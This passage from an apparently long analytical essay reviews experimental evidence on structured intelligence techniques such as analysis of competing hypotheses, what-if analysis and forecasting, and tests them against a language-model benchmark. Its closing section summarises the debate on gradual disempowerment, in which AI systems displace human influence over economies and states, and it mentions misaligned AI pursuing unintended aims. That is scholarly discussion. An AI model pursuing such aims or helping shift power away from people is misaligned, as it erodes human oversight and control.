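If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a 58 per cent chance of an invasion, which reverses the ranking. If this army holds ten exercises for every invasion, the chance falls to about 12 per cent and an exercise is again the more likely explanation. The ACH matrix does not include this starting probability, so ACH can get this case right only by luck.

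### Do analysts have the bias?

In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 62 Dutch military analysts problems designed so that someone who relied only on supporting evidence would give a different answer from someone who weighed both sides. Most of the analysts did not show confirmation bias, and most took account of how credible the evidence was.

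British analysts did much the same in an earlier experiment, reported in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019). The researchers could determine the method used by twenty of the analysts without ACH training, and just four of those twenty added up only the supporting evidence.

These results count against the idea that analysts routinely ignore contrary evidence, but they provide little information about the mind-sets that worried Heuer. A volunteer working on a fictional problem has no position to defend, unlike an analyst who has told ministers for six years that a neighbouring country will not invade. No short experiment has reproduced that analyst's situation.

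### Small experiments with mixed results

Robert Folker, a US Air Force master sergeant, published an early test of structured techniques in January 2000. *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) reported that he had found they had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. According to Artner and colleagues, he ran two controlled experiments with analysts at military intelligence centres, and structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one but made little difference in the other.

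The next test came from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the American government. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) reported it in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, and Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) published a journal paper with the same four authors, title and main finding. The two appear to describe one experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

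The 24 participants were professionals, and half had experience in intelligence analysis. They received evidence in stages, and some of it first conflicted with a hypothesis and later supported it. The researchers measured bias by checking whether people who were confident in their initial hypothesis also saw later evidence as more supportive of it. ACH reduced this bias in people without intelligence experience but not in those with it, partly because the experienced group started with less bias. It did not make either group noticeably more willing to switch hypotheses.

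The study had 24 people in four conditions, so a few unusual individuals could have produced or hidden an effect. Some people in the comparison group also already knew ACH. A later MITRE paper judged that the reduction in bias was not robust, and relayed anecdotes of analysts who proposed and rejected alternatives only as a formality.

Two other studies from the period had no comparison group working without a technique. In *The CACHE study* (2008), Convertino and colleagues gave a shared version of ACH to nine groups of three students. Bias fell substantially among people working alone and in groups whose members began with different views, but it grew in groups whose members began in agreement. That fits the earlier worry about a key assumptions check among like-minded colleagues. Kretz and colleagues compared ACH with two other techniques among 27 junior engineers, and ACH did not consistently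 do better.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In the most informative experiment, fifty practising analysts at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the job, worked on a problem with a calculable answer. Researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group received half a day of ACH training and then used ACH on the problem. The other used whatever approach it liked and received the training only after the experiment.

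The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that Acanda made up 5 per cent of the population, Bango 20, Conda 30 and Dengo 45. They also had twelve facts about the man, such as his languages and clothing, and were told what percentage of each tribe each fact fitted. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent probability that he was from Conda, 31 for Dengo, 15 for Bango and 8 for Acanda. Dhami and colleagues coded the analysts' written work.

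| What the analysts did | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve facts as relevant | 92% | 68% |
| Took account of diagnostic value | 80% | 32% |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% of the 16 who could be assessed |
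| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) made the analysts more thorough but not noticeably more accurate. A random guess would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

Part of the reason may be that an analyst who follows ACH to the letter never uses the tribes' population shares. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share shows how strongly the facts favour it, and by that measure Acanda and Conda are almost level. Conda is the right answer because it has six times as many people as Acanda. Yet about half the untrained group did use the shares, and they chose the right tribe no more often, so this can't be the whole explanation.

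In a questionnaire after the task, the same analysts gave a probability for each of the four tribes. Each analyst's figures should have totalled 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 154 per cent in the untrained group and 177 per cent in the ACH group. The ACH group's figures were off by 26 percentage points on average and the untrained group's by 21. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven if ACH made no difference, so it is only weak evidence of harm. The ACH group was much better at judging which facts were useful but did not turn that knowledge into better probabilities.

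The experiment has two limitations. Only a fifth of the ACH group followed the rule of counting just the contrary evidence, so the experiment tested ACH as analysts practise it rather than as Heuer designed it. And 16 of the 25 untrained analysts drew a matrix unprompted, which made the groups more alike than planned.

Defenders of ACH would add that real evidence never arrives as a table of percentages. The researchers replied that a method which fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. That is reasonable but not decisive, because the CIA recommends ACH for large amounts of data, where keeping track of the evidence is much of the work. A problem with twelve facts on a sheet of paper does not test whether ACH helps with that.

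### Vaguer evidence and larger samples

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tried to address the objection about realism. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases of graffiti, each the work of either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came in words such as "likely" and in the letter-and-number codes that agencies use to grade informants. Each participant first said what probability each term conveyed, so the researchers could compare the final judgements with what Bayes' rule implied from that person's own figures.

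People who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did no better than people who used no technique on any of several tests of coherence, which measure whether a person's probabilities fit together logically. Both groups gave different answers to pairs of cases that had the same structure, and both revised their views too little. ACH users also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither side as if it favoured one. But the participants were not analysts, and coherence is only an indirect guide to accuracy.

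In another experiment that year, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin had people playing the part of analysts judge three hypotheses before and after using ACH. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary, the participants' probabilities were less coherent afterwards and no more accurate than the comparison group's. When the researchers averaged judgements across participants, the averages were more accurate before ACH than after it, and the gap widened as more people were included. ACH users mostly scored two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as though they were independent, which is like counting one official's remark twice because two newspapers printed it. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

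Researchers outside this group also found little benefit. Whitesmith reported in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a criminal case and a chance to collect more evidence. Those trained in ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias both asked more questions that could clear the suspect than could incriminate him, and the two groups' estimates of his guilt did not differ. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

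The layout of the ACH matrix may hinder analysts. In the other half of their 2024 study, Dhami and colleagues showed 161 students and staff at a British university the same kind of information in different formats. People who saw the hypotheses as rows and the evidence as columns were less likely to show confirmation bias. The ACH layout, with evidence as rows and hypotheses as columns, did not have this benefit. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read about one hypothesis at a time, from left to right. If the finding holds up, swapping the rows and columns would be an unusually easy improvement.

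A 2024 critical review of seven articles describing six experiments concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgement and may harm it, though parts of the method might help. The review discouraged agencies from making ACH training compulsory. One of its two authors had worked on several of the experiments, so the null results from Whitesmith and from Maegherman's group matter more.

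Some results are favourable. Stromer-Galley and colleagues (2021) had success with a more flexible technique, but it dropped the matrix and let supporting evidence count towards the ranking, so the result counts against ACH as much as it supports structure. Murukannaiah and colleagues added prompts about premises and critical questions to ACH. Among twenty students, those given the prompts stated their assumptions more explicitly and searched more completely than those using plain ACH, but the researchers did not show that the prompts made answers more accurate.

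### Correcting in the wrong direction

Even a technique that reduced a bias might not reduce error. Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock gave two reasons for this in a 2018 critique of structured techniques.

Biases come in opposite pairs, such as overconfidence and underconfidence, or clinging to an old view and abandoning it at the first contrary report. Training that warns only against overconfidence helps overconfident analysts but makes underconfident ones worse. If events that an office calls 70 per cent likely happen 85 per cent of the time, a warning that leads its analysts to say 65 per cent makes their forecasts less accurate. This is a realistic worry, since a study of more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian strategic analysts found that they were significantly underconfident.

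The other reason is noise, the scatter among analysts who see the same evidence, or between one analyst's judgements on different days. Bias and noise both contribute to error. If an office's estimates are squared and averaged as errors, then

average squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the estimates. Take a question on which the evidence supports a probability of 30 per cent. The office's analysts say 40 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their average squared error is 100 + 400, or 500. A technique that removed the bias completely would bring it down to 400. Halving the noise instead would bring it down to 200.

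Structured techniques can add noise, because each step requires another judgement. In the tank matrix, an analyst who rates the missing reservists −1 instead of −2 ends up with a tie. A colleague who does the same, but rates the unannounced exercise −2, ends up expecting an invasion. They disagree only about where "inconsistent" becomes "highly inconsistent", which the method doesn't define. It doesn't define "consistent" either. Most invading armies bring bridging equipment, but most armies that bring it may not be invading, and an analyst could base the rating on either fact.

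Chang and colleagues explain how a technique could fail, but they don't show that any particular one does. The British experiment gives their argument some support. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the scoring rule consistently across the evidence. Among the untrained analysts, nine had a scoring rule of their own that the researchers could check, and four of them applied it consistently.

### Why agencies adopted untested methods

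Two of the four critics have also tried to explain why the agencies did not test the techniques first. The methods came from respected insiders who had noticed real problems in their own work. Heuer, for example, believed the CIA had given too little thought to alternative explanations in the case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector. He had read widely in psychology but had no training in experimental research, and colleagues accepted his remedies because they sounded right.

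In 2010, when members of an intelligence educators' association proposed testing ACH, Heuer asked whether common sense was not enough to show that analysts would do better by starting with several hypotheses than by weighing the pros and cons of one. He added that he would be inclined to ignore any experiment that did not replicate exactly how the agencies use ACH. His doubts about artificial experiments had some merit, but no experiment could fully meet that condition. This made his claim very hard to refute, which was odd given that he wanted analysts to look for evidence against their own beliefs.

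After the attacks of 2001 and the mistake over Iraq, the agencies also had to show Congress that they had changed. They could point to a training course straight away, whereas a research programme might have taken years and produced embarrassing results. Allied services then copied the Americans, partly to work with them and partly to avoid seeming behind.

In the British experiment, most untrained analysts reorganised the data, invented a scoring rule and weighed evidence on both sides. Many officials told the critics that the techniques, though imperfect, were better than nothing, but the relevant comparison is with these informal methods.

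### Training, averaging and keeping score

Brief training in probability has done better than ACH in at least one test. Mandel gave analysts eight problems and asked them to estimate the probabilities of two alternatives in each and then choose between them. According to Karvetski and Mandel, only 53 per cent of the analysts chose, in all eight problems, the alternative they had rated more probable. After a short lesson in Bayesian reasoning, which taught them to count imaginary cases in a branching diagram, 83 per cent did. This is a modest test, because it requires only that analysts' choices agree with their own probability estimates.

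After the analysts in the tribes experiment had finished, the researchers also tried improving their answers. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as necessary to make them total 100 per cent, which cut the average error by 35 per cent. They then averaged the adjusted figures of all fifty analysts. Together, the two steps cut the error by 61 per cent, and neither involved ACH.

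The comparisons below put the 61 per cent in context. The figures for equal probabilities and for population shares follow from the correct answers given above.

| Source of the four probabilities | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Individual analysts' own figures | 23 |
| The same figures, adjusted to total 100% | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | about 14 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | about 10 |
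| Average of all fifty analysts' adjusted figures | 9 |

Assigning 25 per cent to each of the four tribes would have been much more accurate than the average analyst's judgement. The combined judgement of fifty analysts was about as accurate as the population shares printed on the first page of the exercise. So most of the improvement came from correcting an arithmetical mistake and averaging out the scatter in individual judgements, not from hidden insight in the group. Averaging did add some information, because it steadily improved the ranking of the four tribes, while averaging random numbers did not.

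Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts, so an office may need only a few. Averaging reduces noise but not a shared bias. In the example with a bias of 10 points and noise of 20, averaging the judgements of four independent analysts would cut the average squared error from 500 to 200. No number of analysts would bring it below 100, and the gain would be smaller if they had discussed the question beforehand.

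An office can find out about its biases only by recording its forecasts and scoring them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. If an office gives each of ten countries a one-in-ten chance of a coup and one coup occurs, its average score is 0.09. An office that said "no coup" ten times would average 0.10. Because the difference is so small, it takes a great many forecasts to tell a good office from a complacent one.

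Forecasting tournaments provide those numbers. IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran one in which forecasters gave probabilities for geopolitical questions with definite answers. Averages of many people's forecasts were too cautious. Researchers moved them closer to 0 or 100 per cent, which improved their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. A similar adjustment removed much of the underconfidence in the Canadian forecasts without changing how the analysts worked.

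Since 2010 the American agencies have also run a classified prediction market, in which analysts forecast events and can see the combined estimate. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from conventional analysis on the same questions. The market itself may not explain all of the difference. Its participants volunteered, probably like working with numbers, and regularly learn how accurate their forecasts were. Analysts who write official assessments answer to more people and may hedge as a result. A fair test would assign analysts to the market at random.

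### RAND's proposals to combine the two

Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) proposed adding forecasting to the agencies' existing techniques in a May 2026 RAND paper, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*. Analysts would bring precise questions and numerical probabilities to scenario planning, red team analysis and other structured work. Forecasting would support these techniques rather than replace them, which should make the proposal easier for agencies to accept but would also leave in place techniques whose value nobody has established.

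*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, explains in more detail how a combination could work. It describes a separate method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team develops scenarios, breaks them down into drivers and observable signals, and turns the signals into questions that will have a clear answer by a given date. Forecasters estimate the probability of each possible answer. The team uses these estimates to revise the scenarios, and reconsiders its assumptions when an answer surprises it.

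For the fixed exchange rate, the team could turn "the neighbour refuses a loan" into the question "Will the neighbour's finance ministry announce a new loan of at least $1 billion before 30 June?" The what-if exercise would produce the question, and a crowd of forecasters could then estimate the probability of a loan, which the exercise deliberately sets aside. Because forecasters' time is limited, the team would choose the questions whose answers could change its view most.

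The method is weakest at the step where answers to individual questions are used to judge the scenario. A precise forecast about a loan helps only if the loan matters to the exchange rate, and a platform that scores the loan question does not test that. The method's developers call it exploratory.

### From ACH to the other techniques

ACH produces a ranking of hypotheses, which can be checked for accuracy. A key assumptions check produces a list of premises and a what-if analysis produces a set of pathways, and neither can be scored in the same way. The rule of counting only contrary evidence is also unique to ACH, and much of the criticism concerns that rule.

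A key assumptions check requires as many loosely defined judgements as ACH, so two groups examining the same analytic line may well produce different lists of assumptions. Neither this check nor what-if analysis prompts analysts to look up how often similar events happen.

Heuer and Pherson's test for indicator lists is meant to discard indicators that fit every scenario. Critics have found that it leaves out base rates and can rank indicators differently from a proper calculation of how informative each one is. The test still removes useless indicators, but it is not a reliable way to choose between two good ones.

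Research on brainstorming and devil's advocacy, two of the CIA's other techniques, is discouraging. Groups that brainstorm together tend to produce fewer and poorer ideas than the same people working separately. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies of devil's advocacy in which it did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes left them more confident in the view they already preferred. People may feel they have dealt with an opposing view once they have heard a colleague who was assigned to argue it.

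Having people imagine the opposite seems to work better. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked people to imagine how they would have responded if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way. Those people were less inclined to dismiss evidence that conflicted with their views. Dhami and colleagues cite this experiment when discussing alternatives to ACH. Of all the procedures with experimental support, this one is the most similar to what-if analysis, but it takes a minute and uses existing evidence, while what-if analysis requires someone to invent a future.

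## What is known about what-if analysis in use

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing analysts who used what-if analysis with analysts who did not. The available evidence comes from a review of finished intelligence papers, a survey of analysts, some experiments on similar methods and a 2026 test on language models.

### One what-if in 63 products

In 2014 Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methodology specialists at American agencies. None of the agencies routinely measured how often analysts used structured techniques or whether the techniques improved their work. The researchers then read 63 finished products in three samples and noted each explicit use of a technique.

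| Sample | Products | Used a technique | Which techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), assumptions check, Team A/Team B, indicators |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), what-if analysis, indicators |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |
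| All | 63 | 18 | |

Analysts had used a structured analytic technique in 18 of the 63 products reviewed (29 per cent). Ten of the 18 contained alternative scenarios, and only one contained a what-if analysis. Even if the 63 products had been a random sample, the true share with a what-if analysis could have been from almost zero to about 8 per cent. Some analysts may also have used a technique without saying so. The reviewers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, because almost all of them included a note on how the analysts had done the research.

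The reviewers admired many of the papers written without a technique. But in those from the CIA, analysts usually forecast one outcome, assumed that present trends would continue and did not state their underlying assumptions. One paper's main judgement was a tautology. Where analysts had used a technique, the reviewers found a wider range of outcomes, a clearer line between assumptions and judgements, and arguments that were easier to follow. But they also found that most of the scenario papers in the 2013 sample did not explain how the analysts had arrived at their scenarios.

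The finding of a wider range is partly true by definition, because an analyst who writes three scenarios covers more outcomes than one who writes a single forecast, whether or not the extra two are worth reading. Analysts can also cover several outcomes without a formal technique, as they did briefly in some of the National Intelligence Council papers. It would be more useful to know whether the techniques produced outcomes that a good analyst would otherwise have missed, but the finished papers can't show that.

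### A strong warning with no likelihood

The one what-if came from an exercise involving several agencies. The participants assumed that a harmful event, which Artner and colleagues do not identify, had happened. They considered what might have set it off, what could affect its timing, who might carry it out, against which targets and by what methods, and what its implications were. In keeping with the method, they did not estimate how likely the event was. The reviewers thought the product gave strong warning and described in detail several ways the event could come about.

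An official can learn what to look for from such a warning, but not how much to spend on prevention. Because the event remains secret, nobody outside the agencies can check whether it later occurred, or whether it happened in a way the participants had described.

The CIA paper that began with a key assumptions check was similarly detailed. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each, they gave the evidence for and against it, what they did not know, what would follow if it was wrong, and whether it had once been true but no longer was. In an appendix they stated how confident they were in each assumption, rated how much the conclusion depended on it, and recorded dissenting views. The reviewers thought this had helped the analysts discuss a range of plausible outcomes in a volatile situation. They doubted it would suit a senior reader who wanted a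 single forecast, and expected officials who already knew the subject well to benefit most.

The reviewers considered a crucial assumption in one National Intelligence Council memo open to challenge. They would have liked an assumptions check and at least a brief what-if on the implications if the assumption was wrong. Such a what-if would be closer to high-impact/low-probability analysis than to what the CIA means by what-if analysis.

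These verdicts are all the opinions of three people who knew which papers contained a technique. One of them had spent nearly 24 years at the CIA. They did not assess accuracy, so a paper they praised could have been wrong. The offices that chose to use a technique may also have had more time than the others, or more suitable questions. Artner and colleagues claim no definitive findings and present the work as an illustration of how the agencies could evaluate the techniques.

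### The analysts who never use them

For the doctoral dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart (2015) surveyed 80 analysts at one American intelligence agency. One in three said they never used structured techniques. The margin of error on that figure is about ten percentage points either way, and other agencies may differ.

Analysts were more likely to use the techniques if they had received training in analysis or thought the techniques valuable. The association with use was stronger for training (0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for perceived value (0.23). Training may encourage use, but analysts who already like structured methods may also seek out training.

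Coulthart found no significant relation between time pressure and use of the techniques. This is odd, because almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts considered the techniques too time-consuming. Perhaps all analysts are so short of time that differences between them hardly matter. Or perhaps some analysts cite lack of time when they really doubt that the result would be worth the effort. An agency that wanted more what-if analysis would need to know which explanation is right, because extra time would help only in the first case.

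Coulthart also reviewed research on twelve core techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. If the twelve were those in the CIA's primer, he looked for research on what-if analysis and found too little to support it.

His verdict on the three is more favourable than the later experiments on ACH would justify, and his own detailed findings also complicate it. People were less creative when they collaborated face to face, which counts against brainstorming as most offices do it. Looking for evidence that contradicts a hypothesis, the central idea of ACH, appeared to matter less than weighing evidence. An experiment with 21 graduate students supported both findings. He also found that conflict tends to improve analysis. A what-if might produce less conflict than devil's advocacy, because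 the sceptics have agreed not to dispute the event, so it may improve the analysis less.

### Scenarios and forecasts

The experiments closest to what-if analysis concern scenarios. According to Artner and colleagues, a 2005 book by Philip Tetlock described two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Tetlock's explanation was that people judge an outcome more likely when they see it divided into several detailed stories. They find each story plausible, and their probabilities can add up to more than 100 per cent.

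Suppose an office correctly gives a devaluation a 10 per cent chance, then spends a day writing three pathways to it. The analysts now rate the pathways at 10, 8 and 4 per cent, or 22 per cent in total, although they have learned nothing new about the country. Their expected Brier score, for which lower is better, rises from 0.090 to 0.104. An office that had never considered a devaluation, and so gave it no chance, would score 0.100. Writing the pathways could therefore leave the analysts with slightly worse forecasts than colleagues who had ignored the possibility.

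Heuer and Pherson replied that the agencies use scenarios to describe several futures that policymakers may face, not to predict. This is a fair description of the multi-agency what-if, whose participants gave no likelihood. It is less convincing for some of the other papers that Artner and colleagues read, in which CIA analysts named a most likely course and set alternatives beside it. Analysts also disagree about whether scenarios should include probabilities. Readers who have to make a decision will estimate a probability whether or not analysts provide one. If they think a coup more likely after reading a what-if about it, the technique has affected their forecasts, even if the analysts did not intend to predict anything.

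The pre-mortem, which starts by assuming that one's own plan has failed, is closer to a what-if than ordinary scenario writing. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the method in 2010 and found that it reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. The experiment measured confidence, so it cannot show whether people's estimates of success became more accurate.

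Dhami and two colleagues later trained people in a method called the cone of plausibility, asked them to write scenarios about a refugee policy, and graded the scenarios' quality. The scenarios scored higher on coherence than on the other qualities the researchers assessed, including completeness and plausibility. A what-if may well have the same weakness, because analysts who already know the outcome can make the steps leading to it fit together without making any of them likely.

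### Language models with a what-if procedure

A test on language models came closer to trying the procedure itself. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases from biomedical science, machine learning, social science, financial analysis, computer failures and accident investigations. For each case, the researchers started with expert-written documents, such as an official accident report, and used a language model to prepare a factual background with the conclusions removed. The model under test read this background and proposed hypotheses worth investigating.

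Fifteen models attempted the cases in two ways. In the first, a model answered in a single pass. In the second, it could choose and run a sequence of procedures from a list of twelve adapted from Heuer and Pherson's textbook. The list included what-if analysis, an assumptions check, a pre-mortem and analysis of competing hypotheses.

Another language model then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one in each pair, considering how well the hypotheses fitted the facts, how much they covered and how distinct they were. The researchers combined these choices into a rating for each model in each mode, on a scale centred on 1,500.

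Nine models had higher overall ratings with the procedures, and six had lower ones. The changes ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of 58 for Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged almost zero. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model. The ratings they published also differ by type of case.

| Type of case | Models that improved | Models that got worse | Average change |
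|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific (biomedicine, machine learning, social science) | 3 | 12 | −25 |
| Analytical (finance, computer failures, accidents) | 11 | 4 | +25 |
| All | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The scientific cases required one main hypothesis, whereas the analytical cases allowed as many as the facts would support. The procedures may therefore help a model when it should offer several possibilities and hinder it when it must choose one. The cases also differ in subject matter, so this is only one possible explanation. An average change of 25 points is small compared with the gap of more than 300 points between the strongest and weakest models.

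The researchers noticed that the procedures failed with some models, which developed several promising lines of thought in the intermediate steps but kept too few of them in the final answer. Human analysts could make the same mistake if they imagined six pathways to a devaluation and included only one in their paper.

The results don't show whether what-if analysis helps on its own, because Zhong and colleagues published no separate score for any procedure. A model that used the procedures also did more work than one that answered in a single pass, and the extra work may account for some of the gains. Someone could isolate the effect of what-if analysis by removing it from the list of procedures and rerunning the benchmark. The code and data are public, so this would cost far less than an experiment on analysts.

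The ratings also do not measure whether a hypothesis was true. A hypothesis can be well argued and distinctive but wrong, and no score in this benchmark would show that. The researchers entered their own reference hypotheses, drawn from the experts' finished documents, as an anonymous competitor, and the main judge ranked three models above it. This judge's overall ranking of models agreed closely with the human experts' ranking, so its ratings probably reflect what experts find impressive. But a second language model, used as a check, agreed with the main judge on only about two-thirds of individual comparisons.

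### The case for breadth and visible reasoning

Defenders of the techniques can accept most of this evidence and reply that accuracy was never the main purpose. Artner and colleagues compare analysts to football scouts, who help a coach prepare for an opponent rather than predict the score. In his essay for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, Gustafson calls the techniques "thinking tools" and says they are valuable because they let other people inspect the reasoning. A commander who can see the assumptions, indicators and rejected alternatives can judge how far to rely on an assessment, and colleagues can return to it later to find out where it went wrong. Some practitioners put more weight on insight. They doubt that any technique can replace expertise, but think a good exercise can show an expert something new.

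Gustafson still makes a limited case that structured techniques improve accuracy. He argues that the discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, even if ordinary gains in accuracy are modest. He also suggests that structured techniques may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when France, Germany and the Ukrainian government did not. He suggests that a lack of structure may also explain the failure to foresee the fall of Kabul in 2021.

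This part of the defence is a claim about accuracy after all, because anyone with access to the forecasts could count catastrophic misjudgements. The two examples give it little support. American agencies had been training analysts in the techniques for more than a decade when Kabul fell, and the countries that disagreed about Ukraine may have had different sources as well as different methods. Unless someone checks which offices used which techniques on each question, supporters can explain any success or failure by whether they assume the techniques were used.

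A different problem with the claim about visible reasoning is that the written steps may not be the ones that led to the conclusion. In the British experiment with four fictional tribes, more than a third of the analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own working. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar with a tool in which a person and a language model build an argument together. The tool displays claims, evidence and the often unstated rules that connect them. Among four experts who tried it, similar arguments on the screen could come from quite different ways of reasoning. None of the four was an intelligence analyst, and the sample is too small to do more than suggest what to look for.

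A written pathway is still useful to readers even if the analysts did not think in that order, because readers can test each step. For example, a reader who knows a neighbouring country's finance minister can dispute the analysts' claim that the country would refuse a loan. But readers cannot test a pathway that the analysts failed to imagine, and a detailed paper may make them less likely to ask what is missing.

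### What would show the defence to be wrong

The claim about breadth would be wrong if surprises fell outside the outcomes in what-if papers as often as they fall outside those in ordinary papers. An agency could test this by assigning similar questions to offices at random and having half of them write a what-if. Independent judges would later check whether the paper on each question had described every major surprise in advance. They would have to allow for length, since a paper that lists thirty vague possibilities will cover nearly any outcome.

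Testing whether what-if papers describe a larger share of later surprises than ordinary papers do would take a long time. Even if what-if papers described 40 per cent of surprises and ordinary papers only 20 per cent, an agency would need about 80 surprises in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If one question in ten produces a surprise, that means roughly 800 papers of each kind. Artner and colleagues had 63 papers, only one of which was a what-if.

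An agency could test the claim about transparency within weeks by planting a false assumption in a set of assessments, including a what-if analysis in half of them, and asking officials to find the weak point. If officials who read the what-if versions found it no more often than the others did, the visible reasoning would not be helping them judge the assessment.

Insight is harder to define, but an agency could still test for it. Analysts, divided into groups, would first list every route they could think of to some unlikely event. Half the groups would then spend an afternoon on a what-if analysis, while the other half discussed the event for the same length of time however they liked. Specialists who did not know which groups had used the method would count the new routes they considered plausible, and the agency would record which of those routes led someone to collect information nobody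 had thought to look for. If the groups without a method did as well, the benefit would come from the time spent on the question, and offices could set aside that time without requiring the procedure.

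## Why gradual AI-driven shifts in power are a hard case

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI systems replace them there. Unlike an invasion or a coup, this loss could happen without anyone intending it, and there may be no particular date on which it happens.

### The thesis as four premises

The thesis comes from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from a non-profit that gives career advice, divides it into six claims, which reduce to four premises:

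1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's labour, spending and consent.
2. AI systems will be able to take over much of the work and thinking that people supply.
3. Competition rewards the firms, politicians and states that make the switch.
4. Losses in one domain speed up losses in others, for instance when powerful companies that no longer need workers influence a government.

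If all four are true, people could permanently lose their influence even though every AI system does what its operator asks. The first firms to adopt AI would gain from it, and their rivals would copy them. In one of 80,000 Hours' examples, a company's board later tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price plummets, because the systems had the better strategy. The directors still have the right to overrule the systems, but doing so harms the company. The conference version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

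### Objections and replies

Many critics accept that AI will replace a lot of human work but deny that people would lose power as a result. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, makes the simplest objection, that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Defenders of the thesis reply that people could formally keep these powers while governments had less and less reason to heed them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to rentier states, which get their income from oil and depend little on taxing their citizens' work.

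The comparison is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper's claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong for the two Gulf states, whose rulers have spent oil money on public jobs and services. Those two countries show that a government can keep its citizens fairly comfortable and still give them little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so voters who already have power may be able to keep it.

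Defenders also cite Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the king's name although he has almost no say over taxes. Critics answer that English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, and that Charles I was executed. The example shows that an office can continue to exist after losing its power, but not that the person who holds it would fail to notice the loss.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who also studies how AI could help a small group seize power, disputes the inference that people would lose control if AI replaced them. He thinks the convincing versions of the thesis depend on either misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend, or a few people taking power from the rest. He guesses that other versions are about ten times less likely. He argues that handing decisions to aligned systems could increase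 people's effective control.

Defenders reply that it matters whom the systems are aligned to. A government's AI system might serve the president, who would then gain power over everyone else. It might instead serve the state as an institution, and officials could end up approving whatever it proposed. Davidson asks why those officials would not foresee this and change the system's aims. Defenders answer that competition could stop them, because a leader who pauses may fall behind one who does not. The disagreement is partly factual, and the answer may be different for, for example, a tax office with no rivals than for an army with several.

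Critics and defenders also disagree about money. Davidson expects people to stay rich by having AI systems invest for them. Defenders point out that a worker who loses their savings still has wages, while someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to protect those investments. On that view, people would become more dependent on the state as its need for them declined.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that reinforces the risk. People who see that they are losing their jobs or their influence may organise against the change, so he thinks scenarios without major social conflict are implausible. The omission weakens the premise that losses spread. But Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed, and a conflict between states could make each adopt AI faster. He also says such scenarios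 are unlikely to unfold exactly as described. This is true of any detailed scenario, and the thesis needs only one of many possible pathways to occur.

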